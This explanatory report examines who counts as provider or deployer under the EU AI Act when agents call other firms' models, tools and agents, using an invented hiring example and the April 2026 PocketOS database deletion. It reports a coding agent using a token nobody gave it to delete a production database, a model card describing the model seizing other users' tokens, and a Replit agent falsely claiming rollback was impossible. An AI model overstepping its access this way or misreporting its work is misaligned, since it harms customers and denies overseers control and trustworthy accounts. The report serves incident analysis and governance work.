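# Who counts as the deployer when AI agents call other models and tools

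## How an agent's task passes through several firms

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through other software, for example by searching a database, sending an email or making a payment. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that generates text. A person sets the goal and the agent works out the steps. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the person's role "goal autonomy" and the agent's role "solution autonomy". Solution autonomy includes the power to recruit other AI systems as assistants.

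AI agents often hand part of their work to agents that belong to other companies. Laws and contracts assign duties to roles such as "provider" and "deployer", which their drafters defined with one system and one organisation in mind. When a task passes between firms, it is no longer obvious who has which role.

An orchestrating agent receives the task, splits it up and hands parts to others. A subagent carries out one of those parts. A tool is software that an agent can call, such as a search or payment service. A hop is one handover, from a person to an agent or from an agent to a model, a tool or another agent. Many products already divide work among several agents inside one company. Nugteren sets these apart in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a 2026 policy brief for the Mila AI institute in Quebec, because one provider controls the whole arrangement. The harder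 cases cross company boundaries, where "no single actor has full visibility".

### The hiring example

Employer A, an invented company, has 200 applications for a payroll clerk job. It subscribes to vendor B's hiring agent. A recruiter at A asks the agent to pick the five strongest applicants, run a background check on each before proposing them, and write to everyone else.

The agent runs on B's servers and relies on lab C for its language model. It reads the applications through a connector, a small open-source program that links it to A's applicant database. Firm E hosts the connector as a service. The agent calls firm D's agent for the background checks.

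One well-qualified applicant makes the provisional shortlist. The background report that reaches the ranking step shows a conviction for fraud, so B's agent drops the applicant and sends a rejection email. The applicant has no conviction, but nobody can tell from the email where the error arose. D's agent may have matched another person of the same name. E's connector may have supplied the wrong date of birth. C's model may have confused two applicants' reports while ranking them, or B's instructions may have told it to treat any possible match as a conviction.

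The industry has advertised a similar scenario. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Google's standard for communication between agents, uses the hiring of a software engineer as its "real-world example". A manager's agent finds candidates with the help of specialised agents, and after the interviews another agent helps with the background checks.

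### From the recruiter to the agent and its model

The recruiter sees the request on B's screen and, some minutes later, five names. In Nugteren's general description, the user faces a single interface and does not know that the agent has delegated queries or consulted outside systems. A can decline to use the agent for this task, reject the shortlist or end the subscription. Whether the recruiter can halt the agent halfway depends on the controls B has built.

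B's software then sends C's model a text containing B's standing instructions (the system prompt), the recruiter's request and whatever has happened so far. The model returns more text, which is either an answer or a request to call a particular tool with particular inputs. If it is a tool request, B's software makes the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to C. The model itself does not open databases or send emails. A task of this kind may repeat this cycle dozens of times.

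C's servers therefore process the applicants' details, but C may have little idea what they are for. Model companies sell access through an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests from one firm's software to another's. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, observed that such services typically came with standard-form contracts and few if any checks on who customers were or what they intended to do. C can build a model that refuses certain requests and can close B's account, but it cannot recall an email that B's software has already sent.

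According to *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts as a source of bias, each organisation in such a chain can also add its own prompts but can see only those. A cannot read B's instructions, and B cannot read any that C has placed ahead of them. The description fits C less well, because C's servers have to process B's instructions to apply them.

### The connector and the Model Context Protocol

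B's agent reaches E's connector through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. Its designers had in mind a simpler setup than the hiring example, with a single AI application and a server process on the same machine, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that houses the protocol. E's connector, by contrast, is a remote service that another firm controls.

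The Model Context Protocol architecture consists of a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the agent, so B runs it. It also contains one or more clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server. The server, which E runs here, provides the tools. The client first requests a list of tools, and the server returns a name, a description and an input format for each. The model then generates a request for one of the tools based on those descriptions. The client sends the call, the server returns a result, and the host passes the result to the model.

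By design, the full conversation stays with the host and a server receives only the context it needs, so E learns little. E sees a request for application number 118 and the file it fetches, but not the recruiter's instructions, the ranking or the exchange with D. It can refuse a call, limit how many it accepts or switch the service off. B has much more control, because the host determines which connections exist and what consent they require.

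Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the July 2026 specification that covers tools, says there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny a tool call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation and "MUST" marks a requirement. The protocol prescribes no particular form of user interaction, so B may show the recruiter a confirmation prompt for every call or for none. E may also change which tools the connector offers, so the tools B reviewed in March may not be the ones its agent finds in September.

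### The background check and Agent2Agent

D's service is an agent, and B's agent reaches it over Agent2Agent (A2A), the protocol Google announced. A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another, whereas MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool. According to Ghumare's guide for software developers, *A2A v1.0* (2026), version 1.0 was completed on 12 March 2026, and the protocol moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, alongside MCP, on 17 August.

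To delegate the check, B's agent first fetches D's Agent Card from a fixed address on D's website or from a registry. The card is a short machine-readable file in which D states who provides its agent, what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. B's agent then sends a message asking for a check and giving the applicant's name and date of birth. D's server opens a task with an identification number, and the task moves through predefined states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". D's server returns the finished report as an "artifact", the protocol's word for an output.

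D decides how to get from the request to the report. A2A is designed on the assumption that the remote agent is opaque, and Ghumare writes that the caller does not get "its tools, its memory, its model, or its internal plan". D's agent may consult a court database through its own MCP server, or pass part of the check to another agent, and B will see only that the task is still "working". D, in turn, knows whom it is checking and perhaps why, but not how B's agent will weigh the answer.

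B can try to cancel the task. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, D's server will attempt the cancellation, but success "is not guaranteed", for example because the task may already have finished. D can reject the task at the start or pause it to ask for more information. A, whose vacancy this is, can do none of these things unless B has given the recruiter a button for it.

### Who chose each component

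The firms also differ in how they came to be involved. Suppose that B has connected its agent to a registry of several background-check agents and has left the selection to the agent. The choices then fall out like this:

| Component | Who runs it | Who chose it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring agent | B | A, when it subscribed |
| Language model | C | B, when it built the product |
| Connector to the applicant database | E | B, when it built the product |
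| Background-check agent | D | B's agent, during the task |
| Sources that D's agent consults | D or further firms | D in advance, or D's agent during the task |

No employee of A or B picked D for this applicant, but B selected the registry and A asked for background checks. Those decisions may be enough to count as choosing D, since a company that lets its staff order from an approved list has arguably chosen every supplier on it. But the agent also decided what to send to D, and neither firm approved that message in advance.

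### Provider, deployer, developer and user

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal non-professional use. On a plain reading, B is the provider of the hiring agent and A is its deployer, but the legal tests are harder to apply once D's agent is involved.

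"Developer" and "user" are looser words. Reed and colleagues reserve "developer" for the organisation that creates and trains the model, which is C. In everyday speech, the "user" is the person at the keyboard, here the recruiter, but for Reed and colleagues it is normally the firm that puts the AI to work, here A. They add a "recipient", who experiences the AI's action without helping to produce it, such as the rejected applicant.

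Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company in the middle, which adapts a model for a specific use. They remark in a footnote that the Act's "deployer" is what they call the "user", so the word refers to B in their article and to A in the Act. Other laws divide the roles differently, so calling a firm "the deployer" means little without naming the law.

### The problem of many hands

It was hard to find one responsible party among many contributors long before AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Thompson (1980) called this "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the body as a whole. He preferred to ask whether each official's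 conduct helped cause the outcome and whether the official acted willingly, and then to examine the excuses. In the hiring example, each party has a possible excuse. A had never heard of D, B did not carry out the check, C only supplied text, E only fetched a file, and D did not decide whom to hire.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the problem to computing in 1996. As Cobbe and colleagues summarise her argument, computer systems are usually produced by groups and organisations, and may contain components that others developed. They add that in Nissenbaum's time a vendor would typically assemble the components into a finished product, so one could at least start with the vendor. A modern application often depends on live services, and each supplier keeps control of its own part while the application runs. Cobbe and colleagues call this arrangement an algorithmic supply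 chain, and they use "accountability horizon" for the limit of what any one participant can see along it, which may be only one or two steps away.

Agents move that horizon closer because, with A2A, an agent can add a supplier in the middle of a task. In the chains that Cobbe and colleagues described, a customer's developers integrated a model service into an application, and somebody had picked the supplier. It is hard to say how often agents add suppliers across company boundaries, because few researchers have mapped the commercial relationships involved. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes empirical work on these relationships as "relatively underdeveloped".

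Some evidence also suggests that components that each look safe can cause harm in combination. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which the language models Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, while each model alone did so in under 3%. The study concerned adversaries who combine models on purpose, so the figure does not show how often ordinary chains go wrong. It does suggest that certifying each component separately is not enough.

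### Duties, payment and proof

People who ask who is "responsible" for the rejection may be asking who had duties beforehand (such as testing the agent, informing applicants or keeping a person in charge of it), who pays afterwards, or who can establish what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers often conflate responsibility with liability, the legal obligation to compensate, and so lose sight of answerability.

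The answers can easily be different firms. A law may require A to supervise the agent. A contract may make B liable for the cost or protect B from it. D may hold the only record of which court file its agent opened. A trace, which links the log entries for one task across all the components that worked on it, would settle much of this, but each firm keeps its own logs and has no automatic right to anyone else's.

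The party that bears a duty may also be unable to perform it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, lists what effective human oversight requires: the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. A's recruiter has the authority but can intervene only on the shortlist, after the applicant has been excluded. On access, Jenkins and colleagues note that a supervisor may see only the final output when the relevant event was an earlier tool call or delegated subtask.

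One response is to hold A answerable for everything its agent sets in motion, much as an employer answers for its staff. This rule is attractive because A chose to use the agent and is the only firm in the chain whose name the applicant knows. Reed and colleagues doubt the analogy with staff, because agents are less predictable than employees and other firms hold much of the relevant knowledge. They would keep the user primarily responsible and have regulation reach the others according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. This seems a better account of who ought to have acted differently, but it is harder to apply. In the rejected applicant's case, a regulator would first have to find out whether the false conviction came from B, C, D or E, whereas the simpler rule would let the applicant proceed against A without knowing.

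## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

PocketOS is a small American company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its production database, which held the live data those firms depend on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database.

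PocketOS corresponds to employer A in the hiring example, Cursor's maker to vendor B and Anthropic to lab C. Railway resembles firm E because it runs a service that the agent can call. This chain is shorter and has no second agent, so it is easier to see what each party could have done.

### How the agent deleted the database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software where developers test changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details it was using. Without stopping to ask, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers.

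To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that proves to a service that a program has permission to act. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool. The agent then used curl, a common program for sending web requests, to send Railway a single "volumeDelete" instruction with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane said this took nine seconds. Nobody disputes this step, because Railway later published the same command.

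Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

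Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Cooper as saying that this took less than 30 minutes after they made contact. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was running again "with all their data". PocketOS and its clients therefore lost about two days and a great deal of manual work, but apparently no reservations were permanently lost.

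The two companies describe the backups differently. Crane wrote that the backups were deleted along with the volume, and quoted Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. If that is correct, the recovery, which took half an hour, could have happened two days earlier, and the delay had little to do with AI.

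### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane published the reply, which most of the press repeated, and he treats it as the agent "on the record".

The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that earlier studies found that agents tended to appease users. A model asked angrily about a deleted database will probably apologize whatever the cause.

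The answer is more useful as a clue to the agent's instructions. The most specific rule in it forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. A deletion request to Railway is not a git command, so, read literally, the agent may have broken only a general instruction not to guess, and neither PocketOS nor Cursor had written a rule that named cloud storage. Crane wrote that the rules were consistent with both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own, so it is unclear which firm left the gap.

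### PocketOS

PocketOS chose the agent, added its own rules to Cursor's, and decided where to keep its Railway token. Some readers of Crane's post told him that he had given the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to ACS, an Australian professional body for computing. This distinction matters for whether PocketOS authorised the deletion, but it matters less for whether PocketOS made it possible, because a coding agent can generally open the files in the project where it works.

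Crane's better defence is that nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could do. He wrote that Railway's page for creating tokens did not warn that a token made for domains could also delete volumes. Railway partly concedes this. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a whole account, a single workspace or a single project, and says PocketOS's token had the widest scope. He writes that "the right scope existed", but that the process did not make it obvious which one to pick.

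Even that may be too generous to Railway. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but Abdelwahab's description doesn't suggest that they limit what it can do there. A token for managing the production service's domains might still have been able to delete the production volume. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, a login scheme for outside applications, but PocketOS was using a command-line tool. In the hiring example, the equivalent would be a key for E's connector that can delete applications as well as read them, because A's database supplier offers no other kind.

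PocketOS could have known about the backups, since the warning was in Railway's documentation. A copy with another provider might have shortened the outage to hours, though it would not have stopped the deletion.

### Cursor

Cursor's maker controlled the agent's standing instructions, the tools it could use and the points at which it had to ask a person. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which might "alter or destroy production environments". He does not say whether PocketOS had switched these on, or whether the agent needed a developer's approval to run commands. These are probably the most important missing facts in the case.

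Crane's examples show that Anysphere knew before the deletion that an agent could ignore an instruction to stop. He cites a Cursor employee who publicly admitted in December 2025 to "a critical bug" in the mode that is supposed to stop the agent from acting before a user approves its plan. He also lists other users' complaints about destructive commands. He collected these examples after losing his own data, so they do not measure how often Cursor failed.

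Fortune (2025) reported in December 2025 that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had contrasted "vibe coders", who build software without examining the code, with the expert customers whom Cursor helps to work on the details. A product for experts can reasonably leave more decisions to its users, but Cursor reportedly had a million daily users by then, and it is unlikely that all of them were experts in cloud permissions.

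Cursor seems to have said nothing in public about the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic several days later, and ABC News had asked both for comment.

### Anthropic

Anthropic shaped the model's general behaviour through training. It had no control over PocketOS's files, Cursor's approval settings or Railway's tokens. But it had already seen this model do something very similar.

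The PocketOS agent got past an access problem with a token that nobody had given it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, describes similar "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during trials inside the company. When an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, where it was not logged in, it searched for a token and used one it had identified as another user's. It also found a Slack token and used it with curl to post in a public channel from an employee's account.

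Anthropic also reported that better prompts could fix some of this excess initiative in coding, and that it had changed Claude Code, its own coding agent, to reduce it. Cursor writes its own prompts, so that change did not protect Cursor's customers. The report was available to Cursor, but it is unclear whether Cursor made a similar change. In Anthropic's favour, the report also found the model less likely than its predecessors to take directly destructive actions, so its findings were not a clear warning that the model might delete a database.

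### Railway

Railway set the scope of its tokens, its deletion rules and its backup arrangements. It already protected customers from accidental deletions in its dashboard, where a person who deleted a volume had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request through the API took effect at once. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had called an old part of the API that lacked this delay.

Abdelwahab attributes the difference to who used the API. Automated programs that build and release software rely on a server to carry out valid requests immediately, and Railway's server could not detect that this request came from an agent. That explanation was sound when only engineers' scripts called the API, but by April 2026 Railway was encouraging the use of agents. Crane notes that on 23 April, the day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a server that lets agents manage Railway projects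 over MCP.

Crane says that server shares the API's weaknesses. Abdelwahab replies that the server uses short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to the projects a user selects. The PocketOS agent did not use the server, so the incident does not show who is right. Within days of the deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups.

### Which change would have prevented the loss

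Each firm could have made one change, without help from the others, that would probably have prevented the loss or made it less likely.

| Firm | Change | Likely effect on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Keep the token where the agent could not read it | The agent could not have deleted the volume |
| Cursor | Require a person's approval for commands that use a token on an outside service | A developer would have seen the deletion request first |
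| Anthropic | Train the model to ask before it uses a token that nobody gave it | The agent would more probably have stopped and asked |
| Railway | Delay deletions through the API, as the dashboard did | PocketOS could have undone the deletion the same afternoon |

Some of these changes are more dependable than others. PocketOS's change would have worked, but it relies on every developer at every customer to handle every token correctly. Cursor's works only while people leave the approval step on and read what they approve. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off approvals because the interruptions slowed them down, although their agents could reach credentials for production databases. Two of the agents later deleted tables from production systems. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the organisation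 did not treat the deletions as security incidents. This is one anonymous team, but it shows how a customer can run the same risk as PocketOS for months and see no sign of it.

Anthropic's change would make such a deletion less likely. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of tests on the later model Claude Mythos Preview, reports a destructive behaviour rate of 18–25% for that model in Claude Code, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. The tests started from text written in advance, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary use. The improvement is large, but a cloud provider could not safely assume that the newer model would never delete a database.

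Railway's change is the most dependable because it works regardless of who sent the request or why. It depends on the customer noticing the deletion within 48 hours, which PocketOS did within minutes. It would also disrupt ordinary scripts less than Crane's proposal, which is to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, sent by text message or email.

In two earlier cases, as in the PocketOS deletion, the firm that ran the infrastructure still had what it needed to restore the data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes how, in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database and told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback then restored the data. In February 2026 another agent deleted the database of the education site DataTalks.Club along with its automatic backups, and the data was restored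 from a copy that Amazon's support staff held.

### Who should answer for it

Much of the public blamed PocketOS. The French journalist Baba Aissa (2026) took the headline *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") from that reaction. When another Railway customer, sungkhum, raised the matter in the company forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, someone replied that others should be fine unless they too kept a production key "in a random file". The facts support part of this criticism, since PocketOS left a powerful token within the agent's reach and had no recent backup outside Railway. But the criticism assumes that PocketOS knew, or should have known, what the token could do, and Railway admits that its own process obscured this.

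Crane prefers to hold the vendors responsible. He criticizes Cursor on the grounds that a written instruction to a model is only advice, and that real limits must be enforced by software the model cannot override. The engineering argument is persuasive, and Anthropic's report gave Cursor a specific reason to act on it. But how much Cursor is to blame depends on settings Crane did not mention. Cursor bears much of the blame if it let the agent send the request without approval by default, but Crane's complaint is much weaker if a PocketOS developer had turned approvals off.

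His case against Railway depends less on unknown facts. Railway had recognised the danger of accidental deletion and protected people who clicked a button, but it left the API without the same protection. Railway could reply that its server accepted a valid token, as it should. The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, criticised both the all-powerful token and PocketOS's decision to keep it in its code, which seems right. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines AI losses from an insurer's point of view, similarly finds two places where no technical control enforced the boundary around production: the agent could read the broad token, and one call could delete both the data and the backups. PocketOS and Railway share the fault for the token, but Railway alone was responsible for the deletion rule.

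Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, distinguishes an agent's instructions from its access and argues that access usually determines how much damage it can do. On that view, the agent's disobedience matters less than who supplied the token and who set the token's permissions. Under the criteria that Reed and colleagues propose (contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm), PocketOS and Railway also bear most of the responsibility, and Railway had the greater capacity to prevent the harm. Cursor and Anthropic, which knew more than PocketOS about how such agents behave, bear a smaller share. Whatever each company's share, its contracts may cap or exclude compensation for lost data.

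None of this depends on who deployed the agent. PocketOS clearly did, because it used Cursor for its own work and under its own authority. *Incident 1469*, an entry in the public AI Incident Database, names PocketOS and Crane as the deployers and Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the developers. It also lists PocketOS among the victims, along with its customers and the car rental businesses. Railway had the most dependable way to prevent the loss, but the entry lists it as neither a deployer nor a developer and includes its API only among the systems involved.

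## Who is the deployer under the EU AI Act when one agent calls another

PocketOS was plainly the deployer of its coding agent. The deployer is less obvious when an agent calls another firm's agent. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the European Commission's help site for the Act, explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can serve many tasks, and usually counts as an AI system because it has some form of interface. The ordinary definitions of provider and deployer therefore apply to agents, although the Commission calls its thinking about them "only preliminary".

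### The definitions in Article 3

Under Article 3(3), a firm becomes the provider of an AI system it develops or commissions when it places the system on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system "under its authority", except in personal non-professional activity.

The provider definition relies on two terms from EU product law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a firm places a system on the market when it first supplies the system for distribution or use in the EU as part of its business. A firm puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use or starts using the system itself. A firm that builds an agent purely for its own work is therefore both its provider and its deployer. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre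 on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

The deployer definition depends on the word "authority", which Article 3 does not explain.

### What "authority" means

The Commission explained the word "deployer" in its 2026 guidelines on Article 50, which, among other things, requires firms to label deepfakes and tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) dates from 20 July. InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), a notice from a documentation centre at the University of Valencia, gives the guidelines' reference in the EU's Official Journal as C/2026/6005, of 12 November.

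The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define authority in paragraph 12 as "assuming responsibility over the decision to deploy the system" and over how it is actually used, including its outputs. A deployer does not need technical control of the system if it decides how and for what purposes to use it. The Commission adds that this applies in "decentralised workflows" and within groups of companies. Employer A therefore does not stop being the deployer because the hiring agent runs on vendor B's servers.

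"Assuming responsibility" could mean accepting responsibility, for instance in a contract, or simply taking the decision. The second meaning fits better, because the rest of the paragraph is about who takes the decision. Under the first, a company could avoid being a deployer just by refusing to accept responsibility. The word "and" creates a harder problem, because one firm may decide that a system will be used while another decides how, and paragraph 12 does not make clear which of them has authority.

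The neighbouring paragraphs help a little. Under paragraph 14, employees who work under a company's instructions and control are not separate deployers, so A's recruiter is not one. A company also remains the deployer when contractors or freelancers operate the system on its behalf and under its responsibility and control. But a company that "merely commissions" an advertising agency is not a deployer if it has no say in whether and how the agency uses AI. By the same logic, if A had hired a recruitment agency and let it choose its own software, the agency would be the deployer and A probably would not.

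Paragraph 15 confirms that one firm can be both provider and deployer of the same system. Paragraph 16 excludes hosting services, online platforms and broadcasters whose role is limited to passing on other people's AI-generated content. It also excludes anyone who merely receives such content and has no authority over the system that produced it.

The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in paragraph 5 that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also cover transparency duties, so their examples concern advertisements, news articles and deepfakes rather than decisions about job applicants. But Article 3(4) defines "deployer" for the whole Act, so "authority" probably means the same thing when a company rejects an applicant as when it labels a video.

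### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually without wanting to. A system is high-risk if it is intended for a sensitive use that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, or for a safety role in a regulated product. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online copy of the article as amended up to July 2026, sets out three ways a deployer can become a provider.

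A company becomes a provider if it rebrands a high-risk system already on the market with its own name or trademark. A would risk this if it presented B's agent to applicants as its own "talent assistant", although a contract between A and B can allocate the obligations differently.

A company can also become the provider by making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the original vendor did not anticipate these changes, the retailer has probably become the provider.

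The remaining way for a deployer to become a provider is to change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr gives the example of a company that builds a CV-filtering tool on a general-purpose AI system it has licensed. He finds it much less clear what happens when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and some people in HR use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. If the threshold for a change of purpose were low, a great many deployers would become providers.

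A system's intended purpose is whatever its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under the general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, that purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. On this reading, a customer who uses such a system for hiring has not changed its purpose, so the original provider remains the provider.

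When Article 25(1) does apply, a new provider replaces the first one for that specific system. The first provider must help the new one, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

The change-of-purpose rule depends on somebody changing the system's purpose, but an agent's purpose can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a manager asks a general office agent to deal with a full inbox, and the agent finds forty job applications and ranks them. Neither the manager nor the agent's provider decided to use AI for recruitment. Schnurr concludes that the rule is "not well-suited" to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

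### New tools, new subagents and drift

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. That assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or modify the purpose that the provider assessed. A system modified in this way counts as a new one and needs a new assessment.

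Adding a tool or subagent can meet this definition but does not always. Schnurr wants official guidance to list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risks, including new external tools, new data sources and "agent scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it plan and act. He also points to the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules, which treats a change as substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the risk above the level in the original risk assessment. By that standard, connecting B's agent to a calendar so that it can book interviews adds little risk, but letting it order background checks creates a new hazard because an applicant could be rejected if a check wrongly attributes someone else's conviction to them.

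B can avoid the problem by stating in its first assessment that the agent may call any background-check agent in a given registry that meets certain conditions. The agent's selection of firm D would then be ordinary operation. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to write this assessment. If B writes a broad one, however, it would have to show that its system meets the requirements whichever agent it calls. It is hard to see how B could show this for an agent that joins the registry a year later.

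Who makes the change also matters. If A's engineers connect a background-check agent that B never provided for, A may well become the provider of the modified system. If A selects the same agent from a menu in B's settings, B has presumably foreseen the change. Even that is not certain, since Schnurr leaves open a similar case in which an HR department uses the vendor's own settings to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This leaves the code and training data unchanged but may change the risks.

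Drift, a gradual change in how a system behaves while it is running, is harder still. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. This covers only some drift, because B's agent can start to behave differently without learning anything, for example if lab C replaces its model, firm E changes what its connector returns, or D adjusts how it matches names.

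Schnurr describes a hospital in which four AI systems from different vendors use one another's outputs. The first estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a later one uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor releases a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The alarm system has not changed, but it now receives scores outside the range its vendor tested and may perform worse. No single system has undergone a substantial modification, yet the combination carries different risks. The hiring example could go wrong in the same way if D began to report weaker name matches, each with a confidence score, while B's agent kept treating every match as a conviction.

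The Act's wording makes it hard to call unintended drift a substantial modification, although doing so would force somebody to assess the combination again. Article 3(23) requires a change to the system, and Article 25(1)(b) requires a party that makes it. Drift that nobody caused on purpose is therefore unlikely to turn A into a provider, so B remains the provider and is responsible for noticing the drift. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden.

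### Linked agents as a single system

Paragraph 75 of the May draft, in the part on Annex III (the Act's list of sensitive uses), addresses AI systems that form part of a more complex system. If their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the European Commission would have the combination "treated as a single AI system for the purpose of high-risk classification". This is meant to stop providers from splitting a high-risk system into modules that each look harmless. The paragraph expressly covers "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided that the linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

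The Act exempts systems on the Annex III list that perform only certain limited tasks, such as detecting duplicate documents or indexing files before a person assesses them. As an exception, paragraph 76 lets a component linked to a high-risk system keep this exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. Components that operate independently and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose also stay outside the high-risk classification. The exemption is never available for profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's reliability or behaviour.

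Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, calls this a "limited carve-out". It repeats the Commission's example of a system that is not high-risk because it only writes job descriptions from a recruiter's inputs. In the hiring example, a program that converts every CV to the same format could probably avoid the high-risk category too, but a program that labels CVs as "useful" or "less useful" could not.

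Paragraph 90 of the draft is not fully consistent with paragraph 76. It removes the exemption from any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without requiring that the system influence a decision. If both paragraphs are read literally, the CV converter would keep its exemption under paragraph 76 but lose it under paragraph 90 as soon as an agent called it. This may just be loose drafting, since paragraph 90 also refers back to paragraph 72, which is about something else. Paragraph 76 gives the more sensible result.

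The single-system rule determines whether a combination is high-risk, but not who its provider is when the parts belong to different firms. Schnurr finds it "not obvious" how to divide responsibility between the firms that supply the components and the operator that orchestrates them.

These are also still proposals. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* found no formal timeline for adoption. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

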